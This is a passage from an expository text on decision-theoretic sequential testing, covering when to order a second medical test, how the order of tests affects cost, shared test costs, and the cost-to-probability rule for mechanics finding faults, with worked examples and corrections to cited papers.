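2. Go back to the point where A is positive and B has not been run. Treating now is worth 26.3. If the physician orders B, it will be positive with a probability of 0.58, so ordering it is worth 0.58 × 74.5 − 2, or 41.16 before rounding. She should order B.
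3. Now suppose A is negative. Stopping is worth 0. Ordering B costs 2 and can't change the action, so it is worth −2. She should stop.
4. Go back to the start. A costs 2 and is positive with a probability of 0.38, so running it is worth 0.38 × 41.16 + 0.62 × 0 − 2 = 13.64. Doing nothing is worth 0, so she should run A.

The same comparison applies at every point in a tree of any size. If V(h) is the value of having the results h in hand,

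V(h) = the larger of:
- the expected payoff of the best action now
- the highest value, over the remaining tests t, of Σ P(r | h) × V(h and r) − cost of t

where r is a result of test t. The physician stops when the first quantity is at least as large as the second. *DECIDE-Lab* states this as a condition for stopping: another test is worth running only if its expected gain, assuming the best possible decisions afterwards, exceeds its cost. Those later decisions may include further tests. At p = 0.15, test A has an ENVI of −2 if the physician has to act on its result, but an ENVI of 3.62 if she can follow a positive result with B. A later section covers the one-step rule, which ignores this possibility.

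Because A and B have the same accuracy and cost, five strategies cover all eight of the physician's options:

| Strategy | ENVI at p = 0.15 | At p = 0.30 | At p = 0.50 | At p = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One test | −2 | 8 | 28 | 8 |
| Panel of both tests | 2.2 | 12.4 | 26 | 12.4 |
| Second test only after a positive | 3.62 | 13.64 | 27 | 6.76 |
| Second test only after a negative | −3.42 | 6.76 | 27 | 13.64 |

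The panel is never the best strategy in this table, and the best sequence depends on the prior. The second test serves to confirm a positive first result in patients the physician would otherwise leave untreated, and a negative first result in patients she would otherwise treat. Near p = 0.50, a second test adds too little to cover its cost.

Solving for the priors at which the best strategy changes gives:

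| Prior, p | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Neither test nor treat |
| 0.10 to 0.47 | Run one test, and the second only after a positive |
| 0.47 to 0.53 | Run one test |
| 0.53 to 0.90 | Run one test, and the second only after a negative |
| Above 0.90 | Treat without testing |

With only one test available, the physician should test when the probability of disease is between 0.22 and 0.78. A second test therefore makes the first worth running in many patients for whom it would not be worth running alone. Confirming a positive result with a second test is a widely used way to diagnose HIV, hepatitis B and hepatitis C, according to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*.

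### Sequences learned from patient records

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-optimal Sequential Testing via Doubly Robust Q-learning*, applied backward calculation to data from a prostate cancer trial. The trial enrolled 743 men with suspicious findings, all of whom had a biopsy, and 151 of them had high-grade cancer. For each man, the method started from a risk score based on routine information and decided whether to order a blood test, a urine test, both or neither. It estimated the value of the second test first, and then used that estimate to value the first. The results for the 222 men whom Zhou and colleagues had set aside for evaluation were:

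| Strategy | Prediction loss | Average cost of testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further tests | 0.4704 | 0 | 0.4704 |
| Both tests for everyone | 0.3924 | 0.0360 | 0.4284 |
| Learned sequence | 0.3925 | 0.0287 | 0.4212 |

The learned sequence predicted cancer almost exactly as well as the panel, and testing cost a fifth less. The gain is small, and with 222 men it could be partly chance. It also depends on the costs Zhou and colleagues chose for the two tests. Three other learning methods produced totals between 0.4489 and 0.4637, all worse than giving everyone both tests. A sequence can beat a panel only if the physician has good enough estimates to know when to stop.

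*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (Foo and Chang, 2026) expresses the same stopping rule in terms of losses and applies it to four sets of patient records, covering breast cancer, heart disease, diabetes and deaths in intensive care. In some datasets it was worth waiting for all the measurements, and in others it was better to act early or partway through. However, Foo and Chang chose a single stopping point for all the patients in each dataset, based on average losses. This leaves out the main advantage of testing in sequence, that different patients can stop at different points.

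### Why costs do not add up either

The separate ENVIs of A and B at p = 0.30 add up to 16, but the best sequence is worth 13.64. Two corrections, in opposite directions, explain the difference. The interaction between the tests lowers the value by 3.6. The physician also saves the cost of B for the 62 percent of patients who test negative on A, which raises it by 0.62 × 2 = 1.24. In general, for a sequence that leads to the same actions as the panel,

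ENVI of the sequence = sum of the separate ENVIs + interaction + (probability that the second test is not needed × its cost)

At p = 0.15 this gives −4 + 6.2 + 1.42 = 3.62.

The expected cost also depends on which test comes first. Test R has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, and A and R together have a gross value of 18.6 at p = 0.30. If R also costs 2, the ENVI is 15.84 when A comes first and 15.61 when R does. The physician treats the same patients in either order, but a negative first result ends the testing, and A is negative in 62 percent of patients, compared with about 50 percent for R.

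When two tests cost different amounts, the physician should start with the one that has the lower ratio of cost to the probability that its result ends the testing. Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of the tests, and q₁ and q₂ the probabilities that their results end the testing. Starting with test 1 has an expected cost of c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂, and starting with test 2 has an expected cost of c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁. The first is lower when c₁/q₁ is less than c₂/q₂.

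*Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich, 2011) gives an example with a larger difference. A doctor checks for diabetes using body mass index, which costs $1, and an insulin test, which costs $22.78. If the doctor measures body mass index first and orders the insulin test only when the index is large, which happens half the time, the expected total cost is $28.99. Starting with the insulin test leads to the same diagnoses but raises the total to about $40.14. Mistaken diagnoses account for $16.60 of the total in both cases. The rest is the cost of testing, which nearly doubles from $12.39 to $23.54.

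Tests can also share a cost. In *Cost-Sensitive Classification*, Turney used fees from the Ontario Ministry of Health to price the tests in five medical datasets. The price of each blood test included $2.10 for collecting the blood, which a patient having several tests paid only once. Two other measurements required the same exercise session, so whichever was done first cost $102.90 and the other only $1.00. Adding their separate prices would give $205.80 for a pair that costs $103.90.

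Shared costs can change which strategy is best. Suppose tests A and B cost 2 each, of which 1.5 is for drawing blood. A panel needs only one blood draw, so it costs 2.5 instead of 4, and its ENVI at p = 0.30 rises from 12.4 to 13.9. If the laboratory keeps the sample, the sequence also avoids a second draw and is still better, at 14.21. But if the patient must give blood again for the second test, the sequence is worth only 13.64 and the panel is better.

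Turney, in *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning*, lists other reasons the cost of a test may vary, including earlier results, side effects, timing and the disease itself. For example, an exercise test may trigger heart failure in a patient with heart disease. The expected cost of such a test rises with the probability of disease, so an earlier positive result raises it. If test B costs 2 in a well patient and 10 in an ill one, its expected cost is 4.4 at p = 0.30 and about 7.1 after a positive result from A. Test B is still worth ordering after that result, because its gross value is then 16.8, but a physician who used 4.4 would understate its cost.

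### When a panel is still better

A sequence saves money only if the doctor can see one result before ordering the next test. Turney points out that a laboratory may take a day to report a blood test, and that the doctor has to say at the start which tests to run. The doctor then pays for every test that might be needed. In one of Turney's examples, a patient's tests cost $30, including $10 for a test whose result the doctor never uses. Turney therefore recommends starting with tests that give immediate results, such as asking the patient questions. If every result is delayed, order no longer matters and the doctor only has to choose the best set of tests.

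Even if the physician can wait, waiting may harm the patient. Suppose the results of a panel arrive together, but waiting for a separate result from B reduces the benefit of treating an ill patient from 100 to 90. At p = 0.30, a physician using the sequence treats 192 ill patients in every 1,000 patients, so the delay lowers the sequence's ENVI by 1.92 per patient, from 13.64 to 11.72. This is below the panel's 12.4. The panel is better whenever the wait removes more than about 6.5 percent of the benefit of treatment.

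Delays in diagnosing a rare disease may do less harm per day but last much longer. *PRICE*, a model for choosing tests for rare diseases, gradually reduces the value of a diagnosis as the wait for a result gets longer.

Some patients also never return for a second test. If one in ten patients who test positive on A does not return and goes untreated, the sequence is worth about 12.1 at p = 0.30, again less than the panel.

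### Treating after all, any or most results are positive

A physician with several tests needs a rule for turning their results into a decision. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, by Lucas Böttcher and Stefan Felder, compares three common rules: treat if all the tests are positive, treat if any is positive, and treat if most are positive. If the tests have sensitivities s₁, s₂, s₃ and specificities t₁, t₂, t₃, and their errors are independent given the disease, then for three tests:

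| Treat if | Combined sensitivity | Combined specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All are positive | s₁s₂s₃ | 1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)(1 − t₃) |
| Any is positive | 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃) | t₁t₂t₃ |
| Most are positive | s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃ − 2s₁s₂s₃ | t₁t₂ + t₁t₃ + t₂t₃ − 2t₁t₂t₃ |

The formulas for "all" and "any" extend to any number of tests by multiplying in more terms. The physician can put the combined sensitivity and specificity into the formula for the gross value of a single test and then subtract the expected cost.

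Each rule also determines when testing can stop. Under the "all" rule, the physician can stop after one negative result, so she orders the second test only if the first is positive, and the third only if the first two are. Under the "any" rule, she can stop after one positive result. Under the "most" rule, she always needs two tests, and needs the third only if the first two results differ.

Suppose that test C is just like A and B, with independent errors. Requiring all three to be positive gives a sensitivity of 0.51 and a specificity of 0.99. Requiring any one gives 0.99 and 0.51, and requiring most gives 0.90 for both. The net values of the rules, running the tests in sequence and stopping as soon as the decision is settled, are:

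| Treat if | Net value at p = 0.25 | At p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are both positive | 10.30 | 13.64 |
| A, B and C are all positive | 9.12 | 11.60 |
| Any of the three is positive | −16.08 | −8.56 |
| Most of the three are positive | 9.96 | 14.96 |
| A is positive, and so is B or C | 10.78 | 14.92 |

The last row is a mixture of "all" and "any". The physician runs A and stops if it is negative. If it is positive, she runs B, and if B is negative, she runs C to settle the disagreement. At p = 0.25, working backwards shows that this is the best strategy using these three tests, better than any of the three standard rules. At p = 0.30, the "most" rule is slightly better, because a patient who tests negative on A is just likely enough to be ill that two more tests are worthwhile.

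### Three tests for prostate cancer

Böttcher and Felder applied the standard rules to three tests for prostate cancer. Two are blood tests. FT measures the proportion of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) that circulates freely, and hK2 measures a related protein, human kallikrein 2. The third test is an ultrasound scan through the rectum. A positive decision leads to a biopsy.

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost, if finding and treating a cancer is worth 100 |
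|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 0.91 | 0.40 | 1 |
| hK2 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Ultrasound | 0.84 | 0.34 | 10 |

The burden assigned to the ultrasound is based on the judgment of a urologist who would perform at most ten scans to find one cancer if the scan were perfectly accurate.

These tests give 33 protocols. Three use a single test. The other 30 come from five rules, each with six possible test sequences: both of two tests, either of two, all of three, any of three, and most of three. For a given rule and set of tests, the order affects only the cost, not who receives a biopsy, so the 33 protocols have only 12 distinct pairs of sensitivity and specificity.

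With a treatment threshold of 0.26, the best protocol depends on the prior:

| Prior probability of cancer | Best protocol |
|---|---|
| Below 0.12 | No test and no biopsy |
| 0.12 to 0.27 | hK2, then FT if positive; biopsy if both are positive |
| 0.27 to 0.44 | FT alone |
| 0.44 to 0.63 | FT, then hK2 if negative; biopsy if either is positive |
| Above 0.63 | Biopsy without testing |

As with tests A and B, the best protocol confirms positives when the prior is low, uses one test when the prior is near the middle, and confirms negatives when the prior is high. Using hK2 alone is never the best protocol at this threshold, but two of the three best protocols include it.

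The better order is the one with the lower average testing cost. At a prior of 0.26, hK2 is positive in 30 percent of men and FT in 68 percent. Under the "all" rule, only men with a positive first result need the second test, so the average cost is 1.30 when hK2 goes first and 1.68 when FT does. Under the "any" rule, a positive result ends the testing, so FT should go first because it is positive more often.

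The paper's text obscures this pattern by swapping the positive likelihood ratios of the two tests, giving 2.32 for FT and 1.52 for hK2. (The positive likelihood ratio is the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds of disease.) The correct values, as in the paper's table, are 0.91/0.60 = 1.52 for FT and 0.51/0.22 = 2.32 for hK2. The negative likelihood ratios in the text are also wrong, and should be 0.23 for FT and 0.63 for hK2. A positive hK2 is therefore stronger evidence for cancer than a positive FT, and a negative FT is stronger evidence against it than a negative hK2. The paper's general formula for long sequences under the "all" rule is also wrong, because it includes the cost of later tests after negative results instead of positive ones. The formulas for two and three tests are correct.

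The best protocol need not be statistically efficient either. Böttcher and Felder call a protocol efficient if no other protocol, or random mixture of protocols, offers a better combination of sensitivity and specificity. FT alone is not efficient, yet it is the best choice over a wide range of priors because it is cheap.

According to German figures, a man's probability of developing prostate cancer within ten years is 6.7 percent at age 75 and lower at younger ages. These probabilities are below 12 percent, so none of the protocols would be worthwhile for men in general at this treatment threshold. The accuracy figures come from men who already had raised PSA levels, and Böttcher and Felder warn that the tests may be less accurate in men at lower risk. The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful for two blood tests of related proteins.

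The payoffs can change the best protocol as much as the prior can. In the paper's colorectal cancer example, with a prior of 2 percent, a single inexpensive stool test is best if the benefit of treating a person with cancer is more than about 20 times the harm of treating a healthy person. As the relative harm increases, it becomes worthwhile to confirm a positive result with a second stool test, and then to follow two positives with a colonoscopy.

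### A cheap first test that wastes money

Doctors often begin with the cheaper test, but this saves money only if one of its results makes the more expensive test unnecessary. *DECIDE-Lab* illustrates this with a 71-year-old patient who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The probability of bacterial sepsis is 0.30, and the doctor must either give antibiotics at once or keep observing the patient. Treating a patient with sepsis and observing one without it are both worth 100. Treating a patient without sepsis is worth 45, and observing one with sepsis is worth 0. The treatment threshold is therefore 55/155, or 0.355.

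Procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection, has a sensitivity of 0.77, a specificity of 0.79 and a cost of 3. Lactate, a marker of how severely ill the patient is, has a sensitivity of 0.49, a specificity of 0.74 and a cost of 1.5.

| Strategy | Expected payoff after costs |
|---|---|
| Observe without testing | 70.00 |
| Lactate alone | 73.19 |
| Lactate, then procalcitonin | 80.52 |
| Procalcitonin alone | 82.02 |

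If the doctor starts with procalcitonin, a positive result raises the probability of sepsis to 0.61. Lactate could then move it to 0.75 or 0.52, and the doctor would treat either way. A negative result lowers the probability to 0.11, and lactate could then move it only to 0.19 or 0.08, both too low for treatment. Lactate therefore has no value after procalcitonin, and the doctor should stop testing.

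If the doctor starts with lactate, the probability becomes 0.45 after a positive result and 0.23 after a negative one. Procalcitonin is worth its cost in both cases, with a conditional value, after costs, of 10.76 and 5.64 respectively. The doctor always orders procalcitonin and follows its result, whatever the lactate result was, so this strategy is worse than procalcitonin alone by the 1.50 that lactate costs.

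Judged separately, both tests look worthwhile: lactate has an ENVI of 3.19 and procalcitonin has an ENVI of 12.02. These add up to 15.21, but running both tests yields a net gain of only 10.52.

If procalcitonin were much more expensive, costing more than about 10.9 with the other inputs unchanged, it would be best to run lactate first and order procalcitonin only if lactate is positive. The doctor would then avoid the procalcitonin test in two-thirds of patients.

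Corban Allenbrand, who wrote *DECIDE-Lab*, works for Quest Diagnostics, which sells laboratory tests. The paper's example takes the accuracy of procalcitonin from pooled studies, but Allenbrand chose the payoffs and the accuracy of lactate for illustration, so the example is not evidence that doctors should prefer procalcitonin to lactate. It also assumes that the tests' errors are independent.

### How fast the number of strategies grows

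Let T(n) be the number of ways to plan the use of n yes-or-no tests, assuming that the physician takes the best action once she stops. She can run no test. Otherwise, she picks one of the n tests to run first, and then needs one plan for the remaining tests after a positive result and another after a negative one. So

T(n) = 1 + n × T(n − 1)², with T(0) = 1

For two tests this gives 9, one more than the physician's eight options, because it counts the two orders of running both tests as separate plans. For three tests it gives 244, whereas Böttcher and Felder compared 33 protocols. The plan that was best for tests A, B and C at p = 0.25 is among the 244 but not among the 33.

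Clinical trials can compare only a few of these plans. Trikalinos, Siebert and Lau (2009), in *Decision-Analytic Modeling to Evaluate Benefits and Harms of Medical Tests*, explain that a trial of every reasonable strategy would need too many patients, take too long and cost too much. They recommend using models to compare strategies and choose the most promising ones for trials. But analysts who use models also have to be selective. One report they describe compared 17 tests for acute cardiac ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart, and 4 combinations of them. Seventeen tests can form 136 pairs, without counting larger sets or different orders.

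Working backwards avoids calculating the value of each plan separately. What the physician should do next depends on the results she has, not on the order in which they arrived, so she needs to find the best next step only once for each possible set of results. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich count these sets. If each of N tests has V possible results, each test is either not yet done or has one of V results, which makes (V + 1)^N combinations, plus one state for having finished. For yes-or-no tests, the numbers are:

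| Number of tests | Possible sets of results, 3ⁿ | Possible plans, T(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 | 244 |
| 4 | 81 | 238,145 |
| 5 | 243 | about 280 billion |
| 10 | 59,049 | about 10³⁹² |

With ten tests, a computer can easily work backwards through the 59,049 sets of results, though it could never list all the plans. Each further test triples the number of sets, so 20 tests give about 3.5 billion, and the calculation needs a probability of illness and a best next step for each one.

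## Finding a fault when only the cost of testing matters

A mechanic looking for a fault in an engine can often avoid working backwards through every set of results. She usually tests until she knows which part is faulty, then repairs or replaces it. If all strategies end with the same repair, they have the same gross value, so the best one has the lowest expected cost of testing. Kalagnanam and Henrion considered fault-finding much easier than medical diagnosis for this reason. The calculation doesn't include the cost of a wrong treatment, and the cost of a test is mostly the mechanic's time.

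### The cost-to-probability rule

Kalagnanam and Henrion assumed that:

- one part, and only one, is faulty
- each part has its own test, which shows for certain whether the part works
- each test has a fixed cost, whatever the mechanic has done before
- the mechanic tests the last remaining part too, although she could infer that it is faulty.

Let cᵢ be the cost of testing part i, and pᵢ the probability that it is the faulty one. The best strategy is to test the parts in increasing order of cᵢ/pᵢ and stop once the fault is found. Ten parts can be tested in 3,628,800 different orders, but finding the best one takes only ten divisions and a sort.

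The proof compares neighbours. Suppose a strategy tests part j and then part k, and let T be the probability that the mechanic gets as far as this pair. She pays for j with probability T, and for k with probability T − pⱼ, since she stops if j is faulty. The expected cost of the two tests is

j first: T × cⱼ + (T − pⱼ) × cₖ

k first: T × cₖ + (T − pₖ) × cⱼ

The swap does not change the cost of any other test, because the mechanic has ruled out the same parts by the time he reaches it. Subtracting the second line from the first gives pₖcⱼ − pⱼcₖ. If cⱼ/pⱼ is greater than cₖ/pₖ, this difference is positive and testing k first is cheaper. Any order that breaks the rule has at least one neighbouring pair like this. Swapping such pairs one at a time lowers the cost at every step and ends with the parts in rising order of c/p, so no other order can be cheaper.

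*On Submodular Search and Machine Scheduling* (Fokkink, Lidbetter and Végh, 2016) traces the rule to an exercise set by Richard Bellman and to Smith's rule for scheduling jobs on one machine. Smith's rule orders jobs by importance per hour of work, highest first.

### The motorcycle mechanics

Kalagnanam and Henrion interviewed three motorcycle mechanics to compare their habits with this rule. One refused to give any rules, saying that he could locate a fault by looking and listening but couldn't describe how. The other two, asked to aim for the quickest diagnosis, gave an order for checking the possible causes of each of five symptoms. Mechanics also estimated how likely each cause was and how many minutes it would take to check.

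For one symptom, poor idling due to the carburettor, the second expert's figures were:

| Possible cause | Minutes to check | Probability | Cost ÷ probability | Expert's order | Rule's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle speed adjustment | 15 | 0.263 | 57 | 1 | 2 |
| Clogged speed jet | 30 | 0.105 | 286 | 2 | 3 |
| Air leak | 15 | 0.526 | 29 | 3 | 1 |
| Excess fuel from the accelerating pump | 30 | 0.105 | 286 | 4 | 4 |

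The expected time for each order is the sum of the checking times, each multiplied by the probability that the mechanic gets that far:

Expert: 15 + 0.737 × 30 + 0.632 × 15 + 0.105 × 30 = 50 minutes

Rule: 15 + 0.474 × 15 + 0.211 × 30 + 0.105 × 30 = 32 minutes

The rule changes the expert's order only by moving the air leak from third place to first. Checking for the leak before the jet saves 0.526 × 30 − 0.105 × 15 = 14 minutes on average, and checking for it before the idle speed saves another 4. The expert spent 30 minutes on the jet, an unlikely cause, before doing the 15-minute check for the air leak, the most likely one.

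The expected times for all five symptoms, in minutes, were:

| Symptom | Expert 1 | Rule | Expert 2 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor idling due to the carburettor | 8 | 8 | 50 | 32 |
| Runs unevenly after starting | 24 | 17 | 43 | 36 |
| Fault in the charging system | 13.5 | 13.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Turns over but does not start, no spark | 17.5 | 16.6 | 55 | 53 |
| Turns over but does not start, with spark | 18.5 | 9 | 26.5 | 25.2 |

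Kalagnanam and Henrion report an average saving of 14 percent. They averaged the percentage saved on each symptom, so a minute saved on a short job counts for more than a minute saved on a long one. Adding up the minutes instead gives a saving of 21 percent for the first expert and 16 percent for the second. The saving in a real garage would depend on how often each symptom occurs, which they did not measure.

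The rule was certain to do at least as well as the experts in this comparison, because it gives the best possible order for a given set of estimates and the study used those same estimates to score it. The results therefore show how far the experts' habits were from that order, but not how much time the rule would save on actual motorcycles.

### Errors in the estimates

To see whether mistaken estimates could explain the difference, Kalagnanam and Henrion gave every estimate an error factor. With a factor of 2, a check estimated at 15 minutes has a 70 percent chance of taking between 7.5 and 30 minutes. For the carburettor, the 70 percent range for the saving stayed above zero until the factor reached about 2.5, and they found the rule similarly robust for the other symptoms. At 2.5, the expert's order has roughly a 15 percent chance of being the better one. They describe this less precisely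 as the point at which the two orders have the same expected cost.

The experts' estimates of checking times differed by up to a factor of three, which is more than the error factor of 2.5. The experts also disagreed about which causes were likelier. Kalagnanam and Henrion suggest that this disagreement arose because dealerships mostly service new motorcycles and other garages see older ones. A mechanic who applied the rule with somebody else's probabilities could get a worse order than her own.

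### Were the mechanics trying to save time?

When Kalagnanam and Henrion showed the experts the new orders, both agreed that they were feasible. The second expert was a little surprised but accepted, after an explanation, that the rule's order was quicker. The first expert rejected the rule's order. His own sequences followed cause and effect through the engine, and he thought this was a better way to work.

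He may have had good reasons that the model leaves out. Following a causal path could have made it easier to remember what he had already checked or to notice a second fault. The study did not test either possibility.

Kalagnanam and Henrion also suggested a less flattering explanation, that mechanics who charge for their time might have developed sequences that take as long as possible without seeming unreasonable to the customer. The carburettor figures are not enough to tell whether this is true. The second expert's order would take 50 minutes on average, well short of the slowest order's 77, but a customer might have objected to 77. The expert readily accepted the quicker order, which is some evidence that he had not worked it out. Kalagnanam and Henrion were unsure of the mechanics' motives, so they drew no firm conclusion about how good the mechanics' intuition was.

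### When the last part needs no test

The rule can fail badly if the mechanic is willing to infer that the last part is faulty without testing it. Suppose a machine has two parts. Testing the first costs 1, and it is faulty with probability 0.05. Testing the second costs 10, and it is faulty with probability 0.95. The ratios are 20 and 10.5, so a mechanic who follows the rule tests the second part first, at a cost of 10. Testing the first part would cost only 1 and give the same information, because if the first part works, the second must be faulty.

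If the mechanic insists on testing the faulty part itself, the rule is right. Starting with the second part then costs 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 10.05 on average, and starting with the first costs 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5.

The remedy is to leave each part untested in turn, put the others in rising order of cost divided by probability, and calculate the expected cost. The best strategy is the one with the lowest expected cost. In the carburettor example, it leaves the pump untested (or the jet, which has the same figures), and the expected time falls from 32 minutes to 28. In the two-part machine, it leaves untested the part more likely to be faulty.

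Kadane and Simon (1975), in *Optimal Detection Search*, distinguish a detection search, which has to find the object, from a whereabouts search, which only has to name its location. Kadane's *Optimal Whereabouts Search* (1971) considers a searcher with a limited budget who wants the best chance of naming the right box, either by finding the object or by guessing if the search fails. The best plan never searches the box the searcher would guess. Tognetti's *An Optimal Strategy for a Whereabouts Search* (1968) had already shown this for equally likely areas, where even a searcher allowed as many searches as there are areas should leave one area out and search another twice.

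A final test can still be worth its cost if the assumptions are in doubt. If the fault might lie in a part that isn't on the list, a mechanic who skips that test and relies on elimination may replace a working part.

### Tests that can miss the fault, and machines with several faults

The rule needs only a small change if a test sometimes misses a fault, provided that it never gives a false alarm and that repeated tests miss independently. Black (1965) showed in *Discrete Sequential Search* that the searcher should always look next where the cost of looking, divided by the current probability of finding the object, is lowest. Suppose that the check for an air leak misses one leak in five. A first check finds the leak with probability 0.526 × 0.8 = 0.42, and a second check finds it with probability 0.526 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.084. The ratio for the second check is 15/0.084 = 178, so the mechanic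 should check for a leak, check the idle speed, and then check for a leak again before starting on the jet. But if the same leak escapes the check every time, the second check is useless.

A similar rule applies if several parts may each be faulty independently and the mechanic only wants to know whether the machine has any fault. According to Ünlüyurt's review *Sequential testing problem* (2025), the best order is again from the lowest to the highest ratio of cost to the probability of a fault. The rule for ordering two medical tests has the same form, with the probability that the result ends the testing in place of the probability of a fault. But the proof for three or more tests requires independent results, and test results for one disease are not independent because the disease affects them all.

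### Tests that check several parts at once

Mechanics rarely start by testing parts one at a time. The last two symptoms in the motorcycle study differ in whether the engine produces a spark. A mechanic can check for a spark to decide whether to look at the ignition coil and its circuit or at the spark plugs, carburetion and timing. Kalagnanam and Henrion started their comparison after this check, so their rule does not cover whether to do it.

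To value such a test, the mechanic compares the expected time for the best order of checks with and without the test's result. Suppose a carburettor test shows whether the fault is in the first pair (air leak or idle speed) or the second (jet or pump). The remaining checks take 20 minutes on average if the fault is in the first pair, which has a probability of 0.789, and 45 minutes if it is in the second. The overall average is 25.3 minutes, compared with 31.6 without the test, so the test is worth doing if it takes less than 6.3 minutes.

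With tests like this, the values no longer add up. Suppose another test could separate the leak and the jet from the idle speed and the pump. By the same calculation, it is worth 10.3 minutes alone. Together, the two tests identify the faulty part, leaving only the check that confirms it, and are worth 13.4 minutes. This is 3.2 minutes less than the sum of their separate values, 16.6, so the tests are substitutes. The sum is too high because it counts some avoided checks twice. For example, if the pump is at fault, either test alone would save the mechanic from checking for an air leak.

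No simple ratio gives the best strategy when tests overlap in this way. Lín (2013) proves in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting: Hardness of Approximation* that the general problem is computationally hard.

### When one test has to come before another

A mechanic may have to remove one part to reach another. Herbert Simon and Joseph Kadane studied this problem in 1975 with an example about digging for treasure, which *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches* (Geiger and Barnett, 1991) retells. Treasure chests may lie at various depths at several sites, and the digger has to remove each layer of earth before reaching the next. Always digging the most promising exposed layer is a mistake, because a poor layer may be worth removing to reach a good one below it.

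Geiger and Barnett give a method for cases in which each step has at most one immediate predecessor. They pick the step with the best ratio and do it first if nothing has to come before it. Otherwise, they join it to the step immediately before it, treat the two as a single step, and repeat. When there is only one fault, the joined step's cost is the sum of the two steps' costs, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities.

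Suppose the mechanic could check for an air leak only after checking the jet. The leak has the best ratio, so the method combines the two checks into one step that takes 45 minutes and has a probability of 0.632, which gives a ratio of 71. The idle speed, with a ratio of 57, now comes first, followed by the jet, the leak and the pump. This is the second expert's usual order, so his habit would have been the best if the engine had imposed this constraint, but he agreed that the rule's order was feasible.

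The jet and the pump have the same ratio, so a mechanic who looked only at the next available check would have no reason to choose one over the other. But if she checked the pump before the jet, the expected time would rise from 50 minutes to 64.

The method also handles preparatory work that several tests share. Disassembling a machine takes time and has no chance of finding the fault, so it's worth doing only for the tests it makes possible.

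Kadane and Simon proved that the same principle holds for any set of constraints. The best strategy starts with the group of steps that has the highest ratio of probability to cost among all the groups that could come first, then repeats this with the remaining steps. If steps can have several predecessors, finding the best order is again computationally hard. But Fokkink and colleagues note that any feasible order that takes the groups in this sequence has an expected cost at most twice the minimum.

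### Repairing instead of testing

Sometimes the quickest way to test a part is to replace it and see whether the machine works. Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1994) included repairs in the strategy in the Microsoft report *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty*. If there is a single fault and every repair has a fixed cost, the best order is by decreasing probability divided by cost, which is the same rule as increasing cost divided by probability. Inferring that the last part is faulty no longer saves anything, because the mechanic still has to repair it.

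If she can inspect a part before repairing it, only the cost of inspection belongs in the ratio, because she will pay to repair the faulty part whatever order she inspects them in. The 1994 formula from Heckerman and colleagues also includes the expected cost of repair, which can give the wrong order. Suppose two parts are equally likely to be faulty. The first costs 10 to inspect and 100 to repair, and the second costs 15 to inspect and 10 to repair. Under that formula, she inspects the second part first, for an average inspection cost of 15 + 0.5 × 10 = 20. Starting with the first part costs 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 17.5. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting: A Framework for Repair and Experiment* (Breese and Heckerman, 1996) uses the inspection cost alone.

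Inspecting a part may not be worthwhile. If a part has a 70 percent chance of being faulty and takes 20 minutes to replace, replacing it without inspecting it wastes 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes on average. An inspection that takes longer than 6 minutes is a waste of time, assuming that checking whether the machine now works takes no time.

The mechanic can also give up and call a service that is certain to fix the machine. Heckerman and colleagues treat this as a repair with a probability of 1, and choose it when its ratio is higher than every other repair's. This rule can make her give up too soon. Suppose two parts are equally likely to be faulty, each costs 55 to repair, and a service call costs 100. The ratios are 0.5/55 = 0.009 for each repair and 1/100 = 0.010 for the call. By this rule she should make the call, but repairing one part and then, if necessary, the other costs only 55 + 0.5 ×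 55 = 82.5 on average.

For tests that bear on several parts, Heckerman and colleagues compare two plans: start repairing now, or make one observation and then start repairing. If the second is cheaper, the mechanic makes the observation and repeats the comparison with the new information. Breese and Heckerman added temporary changes to how a machine is set up. In their example, a computer can't print over a network, and the options are:

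| First step | Expected time to repair, in minutes |
|---|---|
| Start repairs, beginning with whether the network printer is on and online | 13.62 |
| Find out where the printer is, then start repairs | 13.71 |
| Try printing locally, then start repairs | 12.98 |

Local printing works with a probability of 0.42. If it works, the computer is largely ruled out as the source of the fault, and the expected repair time is 7.07 minutes. If it fails, the expected repair time is 13.83 minutes. The probability-weighted average is 10.98 minutes, which is 2.64 minutes less than the expected repair time without the experiment, so the experiment's gross value is 2.64 minutes. Changing the setup and changing it back takes 2 minutes, which leaves a net value of 0.64 minutes.

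Heckerman and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated cars that would not start. The method cost an average of $154 per car, compared with $298 for repairing parts in order of inspection cost, cheapest first, and $457 for repairing them at random. A mechanic who knew the cause in advance would have spent $127. The method came close to this best possible result, but it had the advantage of using the same probabilities that generated the faults. The other two methods ignored probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show how much the method would save an experienced mechanic.

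## Choosing one test at a time

With ten yes-or-no tests, a physician who works backwards has to find the best next step for 59,049 possible sets of results. The one-step rule is much quicker. The physician calculates the ENVI of each available test as if it were the last one before she acts. If the highest ENVI is positive, she runs that test, updates the probability of illness, and repeats the calculation for the remaining tests. Otherwise, she stops and takes the best action. Even if she runs all ten tests, she makes only 10 + 9 + ... + 1 = 55 single-test calculations.

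For the patient at p = 0.30, the rule leads the physician to run A, and then B only if A is positive. This is the best sequence, and the physician finds it without working backwards. With A and B, the rule leads to the best strategy at every prior between 0.22 and 0.78. It can go wrong only at the first step, because it treats each test as the last, which is correct once only one is left.

### Gorry's program

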